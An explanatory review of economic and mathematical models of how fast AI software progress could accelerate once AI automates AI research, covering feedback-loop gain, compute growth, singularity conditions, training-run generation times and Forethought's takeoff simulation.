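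The range of possible jumps is wide, but progress in the first year varies less. In the worked example, jumps of 2, 8 and 32 give 1.5, 3.9 and 7.4 years of software progress in the first year, so a sixteen-fold difference in the jump leads to about a five-fold difference in progress.

More evidence may not narrow the range soon. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data might not change either group's mind, because the two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works.

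### Can AI researchers make use of their speed?

One critic of Greenblatt's view thinks there might be no speed-up at all, even if AI comes to do all the research and thinks 200 times as fast as people. Language models acquire deep skills mainly in training, so they get new ones only when the company releases the next model. Difficult research requires a long series of insights, each building on the last. People absorb these as they go, but a model may be stuck with the skills it had at release. If so, the pace of research depends more on how often the company trains new models than on how fast those models think.

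Greenblatt replies that this sounds like AI that automates perhaps 98% of the work but can't find new approaches, which isn't full automation. He also thinks that an AI system able to do everything within the current approach would need to be at least decent at finding significant advances. The critic insists that the systems would do all the research, but slowly.

The critic's point matters however we define full automation, but it removes only part of the jump. In Forethought's model, thirty times as many researchers with no advantage in speed would still make progress 2.8 times as fast. The speed-up would disappear only if AI researchers learned slowly enough to cancel out their greater numbers.

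Another objection is that research taste comes from experience with similar experiments, one's own or other people's, rather than from thinking. According to *You can't skip exploration*, research output depends on how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them, which takes taste. An AI workforce with the same chips gets few extra experimental results, so it is hard to see how it would develop much better taste than the people it replaced.

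However, AI systems might learn more from the same experiments. A company could train its AI researchers on the records of every experiment it has ever run, while a human researcher knows only a fraction of what colleagues have tried. AI researchers could also get more results from the same chips by writing more efficient code and running smaller experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could probably draw significantly more insight from it.

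Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some direct evidence that taste improves from one model to the next. It describes a test on 129 moments when the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed its Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude did the judging, so these percentages don't show that the models have better taste than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it came from new models and not from longer thinking by an old one.

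### What earlier AI systems will already have found

The one-off speed-up would be largest if AI took over research all at once, but it won't happen that way. Forethought notes that if full automation makes research 30 times as fast as people could do it alone, the systems just before it may already have made research 10 times as fast. The last step would then speed research up only threefold.

Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares AI research to picking fruit. Each new generation of AI agents quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then stalls, and the company goes back to paying people to find the harder ones. Progress therefore comes in one-time jumps rather than a lasting acceleration. In passages quoted in the discussion post *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham very loosely estimates that the agents of March 2026 could advance an optimisation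 problem by about a month of professional work before stalling. In one case, an agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. The post points out that the model assumes people are still needed for the harder improvements. The model therefore describes the approach to full automation better than what follows it.

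A rough calculation suggests that the jump is smaller if AI takes over research gradually. Suppose software efficiency triples every year and β is 1, as in the worked example, but other research inputs keep growing as usual and there is no feedback loop. If AI makes research ten times as fast overnight, the next twelve months bring 2.8 years of progress at the old rate. If the same ten-fold gain builds up at a constant percentage rate over three years, no twelve-month period brings more than 1.7 years of progress. The company eventually ends up 2.1 years ahead of the old trend either way, but with the slow build-up it gains most of that lead before full automation.

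AI companies have probably made part of this jump already. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's latest model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the fourfold figure were right, software progress would be twice as fast on Forethought's weights (4^0.5), leaving about half of the 15-fold speed-up.

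Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which the speed-up builds up over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year rose only slightly, from 56% to 59%, while the chance of at least ten years rose from 17% to 32%. But this version starts at an earlier date, so it also assumes higher returns and more room for improvement, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradual automation. Greenblatt considers five years unrealistically long and thinks it hides the one-off speed-up. His own correction, which used a gap of eight months, gave about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

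## What lasting pace results if computing power keeps growing?

If computing power keeps growing exponentially, software progress settles at a steady pace, which Davidson estimates at three to five times today's. The size of the initial jump in pace from automation doesn't affect this. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, the jump would fade and progress would eventually become slower than it is today, but AI companies are unlikely to stop buying chips.

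### Deriving the steady pace

At a steady pace, software grows r times as fast as research effort. In Forethought's formula, where effort is L^α · C^(1−α), the growth rate of effort is an average of labour growth (g_L) and compute growth (g_C), weighted by α and 1−α. Before automation, this gives:

g_A = r · [α·g_L + (1−α)·g_C]

A company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it between staff and chips so that an extra dollar would buy as much research from either. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's weight then equals its share of the budget. If salaries make up half of research spending, α is 0.5.

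Automation changes what labour growth depends on. AI labour grows with software efficiency, because better software lets the same chips do more research. It also grows with computing power, at a rate of γ·g_C. If extra chips only ran more copies of the same AI researcher, γ (gamma) would be 1. But a company can also use them to train more capable researchers, so γ is probably higher. The growth rate of labour becomes g_A + γ·g_C, and software growth now appears on both sides of the equation:

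g_A = r · [α·(g_A + γ·g_C) + (1−α)·g_C]

Collecting the g_A terms on the left gives the steady pace after automation:

g_A = r · [αγ + (1−α)] · g_C / (1 − αr)

The product αr in the denominator is the loop gain. As long as the gain is below one, dividing by 1−αr multiplies software growth by a finite amount.

### Why the loop multiplies growth by 1/(1−αr)

Suppose the loop gain is 0.5 and extra chips raise software efficiency by 1%. AI labour is then 1% more productive, which in the long run raises software efficiency by another 0.5%. That makes AI labour 0.5% more productive, which adds 0.25%, and so on. The gains continue indefinitely, but each is half the size of the one before, so they add up to 2%, including the first 1%. For any loop gain x below one, the initial gain is multiplied by 1 + x + x² + x³ + …, which equals 1/(1−x).

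| Loop gain | First three returns on a 1% rise | Total after three returns | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30%, 0.09%, 0.03% | 1.42% | 1.43% |
| 0.5 | 0.50%, 0.25%, 0.13% | 1.88% | 2% |
| 0.67 | 0.67%, 0.44%, 0.30% | 2.4% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.90%, 0.81%, 0.73% | 3.4% | 10% |

A small increase in the gain raises the multiplier more as the gain approaches one. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10. At a gain of one or more, the returns don't shrink and the sum is infinite. There is then no steady pace, and software progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding chips.

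### Davidson's example and the calculator

Davidson works through a simple case in which labour and computing power have equal weight (α = 0.5) and currently grow at the same rate. He assumes that doubling computing power doubles AI labour twice, once from running more copies and once from training smarter models, so γ is 2.

After automation, labour therefore grows twice as fast as before, even without the loop, while computing power for experiments grows at its old rate. Research effort grows at the average of these two rates, or 1.5 times as fast as before. The loop then multiplies software growth by 3 if the gain is 0.67, so software progress ends up 4.5 times as fast as today. If the gain is 0.5, the loop multiplies growth by 2, and software progress ends up three times as fast.

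In July 2026 Forethought released a calculator based on the same reasoning. The user enters today's growth in human researchers (g_L), the growth in computing power (g_C), γ, α and the loop gain, which the calculator labels r_cog. The calculator assumes that computing power for both training and running AI systems keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. Davidson's own quick best guesses give software progress 3.3 times as fast as today's. Many combinations of inputs give that figure. For instance, a loop gain of 0.55 would produce it under the other assumptions of the earlier example.

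If software supplies half of overall AI progress and chips the other half, overall progress speeds up only 2.1-fold, because the contribution from chips grows no faster than before.

The calculator's description defines γ as the effect of training compute on each researcher's productivity, and mentions separately that the number of researchers grows with computing power. Read literally, that would make labour grow at (1+γ)·g_C. But the description gives the growth rate as γ·g_C, so γ has to cover both effects. At a loop gain of 0.5, a user who entered 1 for the gain in productivity and left out the growth in the number of researchers would get a twofold speed-up instead of a threefold one.

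Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a γ of 2 is reasonable, or may be slightly low. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and each point is equivalent to having roughly 16% to 35% more AI researchers. Doubling training compute is therefore equivalent to one to two doublings of the workforce through quality alone. Adding one doubling for extra copies puts γ between 2 and 3. This is weak evidence, because the value of a point comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the studies covered different tasks and older models.

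The result also depends on how fast human labour grows today, because that sets the baseline. In Greenblatt's figures, research staff effectively doubles each year, after his discount for scarcer talent, while computing power grows fourfold. Labour therefore grows half as fast as computing power. With a gain of 0.5, the steady pace becomes four times today's, compared with three times if the two grew equally fast. Automation helps more here because it replaces a slower-growing input.

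### From the jump to the steady pace

With growing chips, the equation for the slowdown gains a second term:

dg/dt = −β(1−αr)·g² + λ·[αγ + (1−α)]·g_C·g

The first term is the slowdown as ideas get harder to find, partly offset by the loop. The second is the speedup from new chips. The slowdown is larger when progress is fast and the speedup is larger when progress is slow, so progress moves toward the steady pace, where the two cancel.

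Suppose staff, computing power and software efficiency all triple every year before automation, which makes r 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 2, as in Davidson's example, and let λ and β both be 0.6. Then β(1−αr) is 0.3, so a ten-fold jump on fixed chips follows the same path as in the original worked example. The table compares that path with two others in which computing power keeps tripling. All paces are relative to today's.

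| Years since automation | Fixed chips, ten-fold jump | Growing chips, ten-fold jump | Growing chips, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

If computing power keeps growing, the first year brings 5.7 years of software progress, compared with 4.4 without that growth. After four years, the totals are 15.6 years with growth and 8.0 without it. At the steady pace, software efficiency doubles every two and a half months, instead of every seven and a half months as it does today.

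In the last column, AI researchers at first add no more than the people they replace. Progress still accelerates over the next few years, because AI labour grows with chips and software in a way that human staff cannot. The acceleration ends at three times the old pace and depends on new chips throughout, but someone watching the company during those years might take it for the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for acceleration that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

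β and λ affect how quickly the pace settles, but the steady pace depends on them only through their ratio, r.

### How r can be above one while the loop gain is below one

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles in the long run when all research effort doubles, including labour and computing power for experiments. Better software increases only the labour. If labour's weight in research, α, is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, and software doubles only half as many times in the long run. Runaway progress on fixed chips therefore requires r to be above 1/α, which is 2 when labour has half the weight and 3 when it has a third. In Davidson's 4.5-fold case, progress settles at a steady pace even though r is 1.33. The simpler rule that r must exceed one holds only when research consists entirely of thinking, so that α is 1.

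This difference explains how two papers can draw opposite conclusions from the same estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research from the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that, if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour and cuts each estimate to a third. The loop gains are then 0.4 to 0.63, so growth is multiplied by 1.7 to 2.7 rather than accelerating without limit.

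Chan and colleagues explain in a note that their r counts only increases in labour, which makes it lower than an r for all inputs. In the notation used here, their r is the loop gain. The estimates they cite probably don't measure it, because they come from a period when computing power was also growing quickly, and some of the software progress was due to the extra experiments. If staff, computing power and software efficiency all triple every year, dividing software growth by staff growth gives 1. The return to labour alone, at α = 0.5, is only 0.5, because the extra computing power also contributed to the software growth. Chan and colleagues accept that rapid growth in computing power could have biased the estimates upward, and they treat the shortage of computing power as a separate possible bottleneck.

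Ho and Whitfill also try a more direct calculation, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold), staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and software efficiency at about 1.1 (threefold). With a weight of 0.67 on computing power and 0.33 on staff, research effort grew at 1.15. This makes r about 0.96 and the loop gain about 0.32, far too low for a software intelligence explosion. Even with a loop this weak, setting γ to 2 gives a lasting pace of software progress 2.2 times today's.

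The loop gain could be higher than r times α, because that product is correct only if doubling software efficiency doubles AI labour. Davidson's example counts a doubling of chips as two doublings of labour, because chips can also be used to train smarter AI researchers. Better training methods can also produce smarter researchers. If a doubling of software efficiency also counted as two doublings of labour, a gain of 0.5 would become 1.0 and there would no longer be a steady pace. This correction would count the same benefit twice if A already measured AI research labour per chip, but it may well be appropriate if A measures training efficiency, as it does in most historical estimates. Davidson's calculator avoids the problem by taking the loop gain as an input, but the user then has to estimate it.

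### If labour's weight falls

All these multiples are based on α staying constant as AI labour grows. If experiments limit research, α would fall instead.

In Davidson's example with r at 1, the steady pace is three times today's when α is 0.5, twice today's when α is 0.33, and 1.7 times today's when α is 0.25. When α is zero, effort grows only as fast as computing power, so there is no lasting speed-up. Ho and Whitfill describe this extreme case, in which research needs both inputs and effort becomes proportional to computing power for experiments, whatever the value of r. The initial jump might still be large, since it happens before labour becomes so plentiful that computing power alone limits research.

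Research budgets are already changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start. This growth shows AI labour replacing or adding to human labour, but not whether the two together still have the same weight in research as before.

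### If chip growth slows

The steady pace is proportional to g_C, so if growth in computing power slows, software progress slows by the same proportion. In the threefold example, computing power triples every year. If its growth fell to 44% a year, software would progress exactly as fast as it does today. Without automation, and with hiring slowed as much as computing growth, software would progress only a third as fast.

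Greenblatt expects that computing power may be growing substantially more slowly by the time AI automates research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. Local opposition is another, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. More capable AI could also speed up growth in computing power, because it can earn the money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop, in which higher output finances further research, so g_C is determined within the model instead of being fixed in advance.

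A slowdown in the growth of computing power would affect AI progress most directly if experiments are the main constraint on research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that computing power for experiments is the only research input that matters, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the model simple. In the model, AI capability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute. A slowdown therefore reduces capability both by making training runs smaller and by limiting the experiments that improve software efficiency.

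Slower chip growth could also make software less useful, because many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low training compute. In an extreme version from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If software efficiency and training compute both triple every year, capability grows ninefold a year. If automation makes software efficiency grow 27-fold a year instead, capability grows faster until software efficiency overtakes training compute, then returns to growing ninefold a year. If training compute stopped growing at that point, capability would stop growing too, however good the software became.

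Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past improvements have favoured large scales. Companies expected to have far more computing power each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on the chips they already had. AI researchers facing a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for these methods, and past data can't show how many exist.

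## What keeps growth finite when returns are above one?

If the loop gain is above one, software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and in the equations software efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. (If research consists only of thinking, the loop gain is r.) Since that can't happen in reality, something has to end the acceleration first.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known prediction from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is still finite. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow by about 1970. The date of the singularity was only the latest by which the pattern had to change, and it changed more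 than fifty years earlier.

A singularity in a takeoff model's equations implies that growth speeds up for as long as the equations hold, and that they must stop holding before a certain date. We can't infer from it how far progress will go. Ord compares this to physics, where a singularity often marks the point at which a model breaks down. But if software improves a billionfold before levelling off, an equation with a singularity might still describe most of that improvement well.

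The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r. Under the Jones law, it comes 1/(β(r−1)·g0) years after automation, where g0 is the growth rate just after the initial jump. With β = 1 and a ten-fold jump, that is five and a half months for r = 1.2, eleven months for r = 1.1 and nine years for r = 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that if r is known to be above one but might be arbitrarily close to it, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come in their model. When they let improvements arrive at random times instead of continuously, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the single date becomes a distribution of possible dates.

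### Ord's test

Most takeoff models assume that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. Under that assumption, anything that grows faster than an exponential also reaches infinity. Ord drops the assumption and lets dA/dt be any function f(A). At level A, progress moves at speed f(A), so a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A0 to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

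If this integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, A reaches infinity at time t*. If it doesn't, A never gets there. (f also has to stay above zero all the way up, or progress stops.)

When f = A, the integral of 1/A is ln A, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

With f = A·ln A, the integral is ln(ln A), which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum is infinite. The solution is A = A0^(e^t), in which the exponent grows exponentially. A therefore overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

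With f = A², the integral is 1/A0, which is finite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so all the doublings together take twice as long as the first.

The table scales all three cases so that the first doubling takes twelve months. (The A·ln A case has to start above A = 1, where ln A is zero, so it starts at 2.)

| f(A) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
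|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| A·ln A | 7 months | 1.7 months | 3.5 years | 4.4 years | never |
| A² | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Growth can be very fast without ever becoming infinite. The A·ln A curve has no singularity, yet it makes a millionfold gain about ten months sooner than the Jones law with r = 1.6, which reaches a singularity soon after its own millionfold gain.

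Ord suggests one way to get a curve like A·ln A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the community's size, then their total output is proportional to A·ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. But Ord concedes that it occupies a narrow zone. Any duplication of work, or any increase in the difficulty of ideas, could easily push the curve out of it.

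Measuring an AI company's progress over a limited range cannot settle whether the integral converges, because that depends on f at every level up to infinity. Suppose software improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A stays finite at every future date, even though the first few months look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts accelerating growth as some evidence for an explosion.

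### The time to go once round the loop

These equations assume that each improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, a company has to test an idea, train a new model with it and start using that model. Ord's Forethought paper calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If every round takes at least a month, a company completes at most twelve rounds in a year. Each round starts from a finite level and adds a finite amount, so A is finite at the end of the year, however large each gain is. For example, suppose each round adds A², the case that reached infinity in the table. Starting from 1, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the first five rounds. This is faster than any exponential growth, but with continuous feedback, the same rule would have reached infinity after one month.

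A singularity therefore requires rounds to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. A must also grow without limit over those rounds, though each gain can be smaller than the last. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient.

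He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, but that means little in practice. Starting from A = 1, the first loop passes 10^600 after four rounds, or about 2.1 units of time. The second takes about 100 units to reach infinity, and after 50 units A is only about 70.

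Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They assume a fixed delay between an improvement in software and its effect on research effort, and prove that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity. When r is above one, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r during each delay. With r = 1.1 and a one-month delay, the number of times A has doubled would eventually grow by about 10% a month.

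Training runs and experiments set a minimum generation time in AI research. A training run processes its data in sequence, and researchers can't learn from an experiment until it has run for a while. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that each generation would multiply A by a roughly constant factor. Growth would then speed up while generations were getting shorter, settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as software approached its limits.

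### Objections to the loop-time argument

Some loops are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord replies that such loops cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model would soon run out of useful changes.

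AI researchers could also work on shortening the rounds. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described AI systems that do the research behind faster chips. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and chip speed reaches infinity after four years. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered a similar loop in which AI systems speed up their own training. Ord accepts the mathematics but expects training time to reach a minimum, after which this loop could no longer take progress to infinity.

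This reply rules out infinite growth but still allows a lot of acceleration. Cutting a three-month training run to one day takes six or seven halvings, and each halving may require only a little more software progress. In a typical explosion in Forethought's simulation of takeoff, software doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles. A company that also wants to halve its training time would need six doublings instead of five.

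Doubling times can fall towards zero even if rounds do not get shorter. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, …, the first round contains one doubling and the fifth contains almost eleven. Ord argues that doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. Falling doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but only a falling generation time can produce a singularity. Using another measure of A, such as its logarithm, doesn't change this, because the number of rounds in a year stays the same.

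The most practical objection is that it doesn't matter whether growth stays finite if it is still overwhelming. Ord agrees that finite growth can be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve.

How much the rounds slow growth depends on their length relative to the doubling time. Ord gives the example of a microphone that howls because it is too near its speaker. The sound grows in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone each time, but even at a distance of thirty metres each step lasts only a tenth of a second. People often hear a continuous rise, and a continuous equation describes it well. In the ten-fold worked example, software initially doubles about every 23 days, but the training runs for a new model can take months, so the continuous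 equation is a poor approximation from the start for loops that depend on such runs.

### How far is software from its limits?

Software improvement must also have a limit, because no program will make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Ord lists several levels at which progress could stop. An AI system might approach the best possible use of its resources, or only the best that neural networks or silicon chips allow. It might run short of training data much earlier, or become too complex to keep improving. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says the exact shape of the curve may not matter if progress stops not far above today's level.

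Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimate the distance by comparing AI with people. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 while learning over a lifetime. If the two are equally capable, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1 million times.

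They then guess how far human learning is from the best possible learning on the same amount of computing.

| Source of further gains | Guess |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Spending more learning time on relevant subjects | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Escaping the physical constraints on brains | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10-fold |
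| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

The first row has the widest range. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections between neurons but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, at one per second. A rule of thumb for language models is to use about twenty pieces of data for each adjustable number. If that rule applied to brains, they would have far too little data for their size, and a smaller network trained on more data could match them with about 1/30,000 of the computation. The paper acknowledges that the best ratio for brains may be completely different.

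Multiplying the guesses gives a gain of between 10^4 and 10^14. The paper lowers the top of the range to 10^10 because 10^14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people puts the limit at 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first system that can automate AI research. AI companies have recently increased their effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, about tenfold a year. At that rate, the range equals 6 to 16 years of overall AI progress.

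Such gains would be far larger than any yet seen. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and that no documented gain was much bigger. That figure measures reductions in the computing power needed to reproduce an old capability. The limit in the simulation instead concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same computing power, which may leave more room for improvement.

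### The simulation

Forethought's simulation has three main inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Loop gain just after automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth and less important input is λα, the immediate benefit from more AI labour, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. The simulation holds the number of chips fixed and moves forward one software doubling at a time. To get the first doubling time, it takes Forethought's estimate of the recent doubling time, three months, and divides it by the initial jump. After each doubling, it multiplies the doubling time by 2^(λα·(1/x − 1)), where x is the loop gain at that moment.

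After each doubling of efficiency, the simulation lowers x by a fixed amount, chosen so that x reaches zero exactly at the limit. Halfway to the limit, counted in doublings, the loop gain is half its starting value. A gain that starts at 1.2 therefore drops below one after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, this happens once efficiency has risen about 70-fold. If the gain starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for 72% of the distance.

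If every input takes its median value, the pace of progress rises by only about 30% over the first four or five months and returns to its starting level after roughly nine months. The first year brings a little over four years of overall AI progress. Although the loop gain starts above one in this run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump.

The authors ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. This gave the following probabilities:

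| Overall AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. For a sense of scale, the paper cites Greenblatt's estimate that six years of overall progress, a millionfold rise in effective compute, might give a company a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

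Limits to software account for much of the drop from 57% to 18%. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a limit at least ten orders of magnitude away, and the loop gain has to stay high for most of that distance. Fitting thirty years into one is impossible in the simulation, because the furthest limit is sixteen years of progress away. According to the paper, such a speedup would take a major paradigm shift that allowed great progress without much more effective compute.

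They call the model "extremely basic" and their estimate of the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". They also guess at how the loop gain declines. It might fall sharply long before the limit, for instance if further improvements required experiments too large for the available chips, or it might hardly fall until software was within a factor of ten of the limit. The simulation represents capability as a single number and leaves out how AI systems would improve software, for example by generating training data. It also leaves out radical new approaches and an early end to progress with current methods, so they expect it to understate the chances of very large and very small explosions. It assumes that nobody slows progress by pausing to check whether the new systems are safe. But it also fixes the number of chips, which makes the forecast too low if companies keep adding more.

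### Can so rough a model support a forecast?

In an online discussion of the simulation, one reader argued that the model was far more detailed than the evidence behind it. The reader asked why a better learning method should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or three-million-fold one. Known physical limits barely narrow the range. The reader also worried that the paper's length, equations and thousands of random draws would make the forecast seem better founded than it was, especially to people who read only the headline numbers.

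Davidson replied that the model was four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated each input in several ways. He agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially weak and that a wider range would be reasonable. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's claim to forecast how big an explosion would be. But he defended running the simulation because it helped him understand what his own guesses implied and let other people substitute theirs. He also thought the paper contained some real evidence. For example, ten years of progress would require efficiency to rise by about ten factors of ten, and even a loop gain that started above one would have a good chance of falling below one during an increase that large.

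Another reader then pointed out that Forethought's top figure for the limits was too low even by its own guesses, so Davidson tested a range whose top was six orders of magnitude higher. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years rose from around 15% to about 25%. The critic's objection is therefore much stronger against the ten-year estimate, which depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to measure, than against the three-year estimate. The three-year estimate depends mostly on the initial jump, for which there is at least some indirect evidence.

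In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that Davidson's detailed theory comes down to a rule of thumb, about five years of AI progress in one year and then a plateau, and that the five years are "just guesswork". He thinks that where the plateau falls matters a great deal for society. Five years of progress might end with systems that people can still control, or might go past that point.

### Just below one and just above it

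The worked example, which assumes a tenfold jump, fixed chips and β = 1, shows how much depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table gives years of software progress since automation.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After 3 months | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| After 6 months | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| After 9 months | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
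| After 12 months | 4.4 | 6.7 | 10 | infinite |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 19 years | 2.7 years | 15 months | 8 months |

(With β at 1, an r of 1.1 requires λ to be 1.1, which means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace. β = 0.5 with λ = 0.6 gives the same path without this oddity.)

Moving r from just below 1 to just above it makes little difference in the first three months. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 increases progress over that period from 2.2 years to 2.9. The size of the initial jump matters much more. With r at 1.0, a five-fold jump gives 1.3 years of progress in the same period, and a twenty-fold jump gives 5.0.

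An observer would also struggle to tell which side of the threshold a company was on. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements someone has to see to distinguish steady exponential growth from accelerating growth. If each improvement makes software 10% more efficient, their formula gives about 70 improvements to tell r = 1.0 from r = 1.1 with a 5% chance of error. By then software is more than 800 times as efficient and, if r is 1.1, over five months have passed. Real observers would need longer, because the formula assumes they see every improvement as it happens and know exactly how often improvements came at the start.

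After the first half-year, the paths separate quickly. With r at 1.1, the curve reaches infinity after 10.9 months. But it passes the lowest of Forethought's limits, a millionfold gain, after eight months, and the highest, a gain of 10^16, about eight days before it reaches infinity. By then software would have to double every 14 hours, which neither the limits nor the length of a training run would allow.

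Even a short minimum loop time changes the result. Suppose the company can deploy improved AI researchers only once a month, and its research labour stays constant in between.

| Years of software progress, with monthly rounds | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| After 12 months | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 9.7 |

With r at 1.1, the first year now brings 9.7 years of progress instead of infinitely many. With r at 0.7, it brings 4.1 years instead of 4.4. Slow rounds reduce progress most when r is high, because more of that progress comes from feedback. Any increase in r still adds to the first year's progress, but there is no sudden jump at r = 1.

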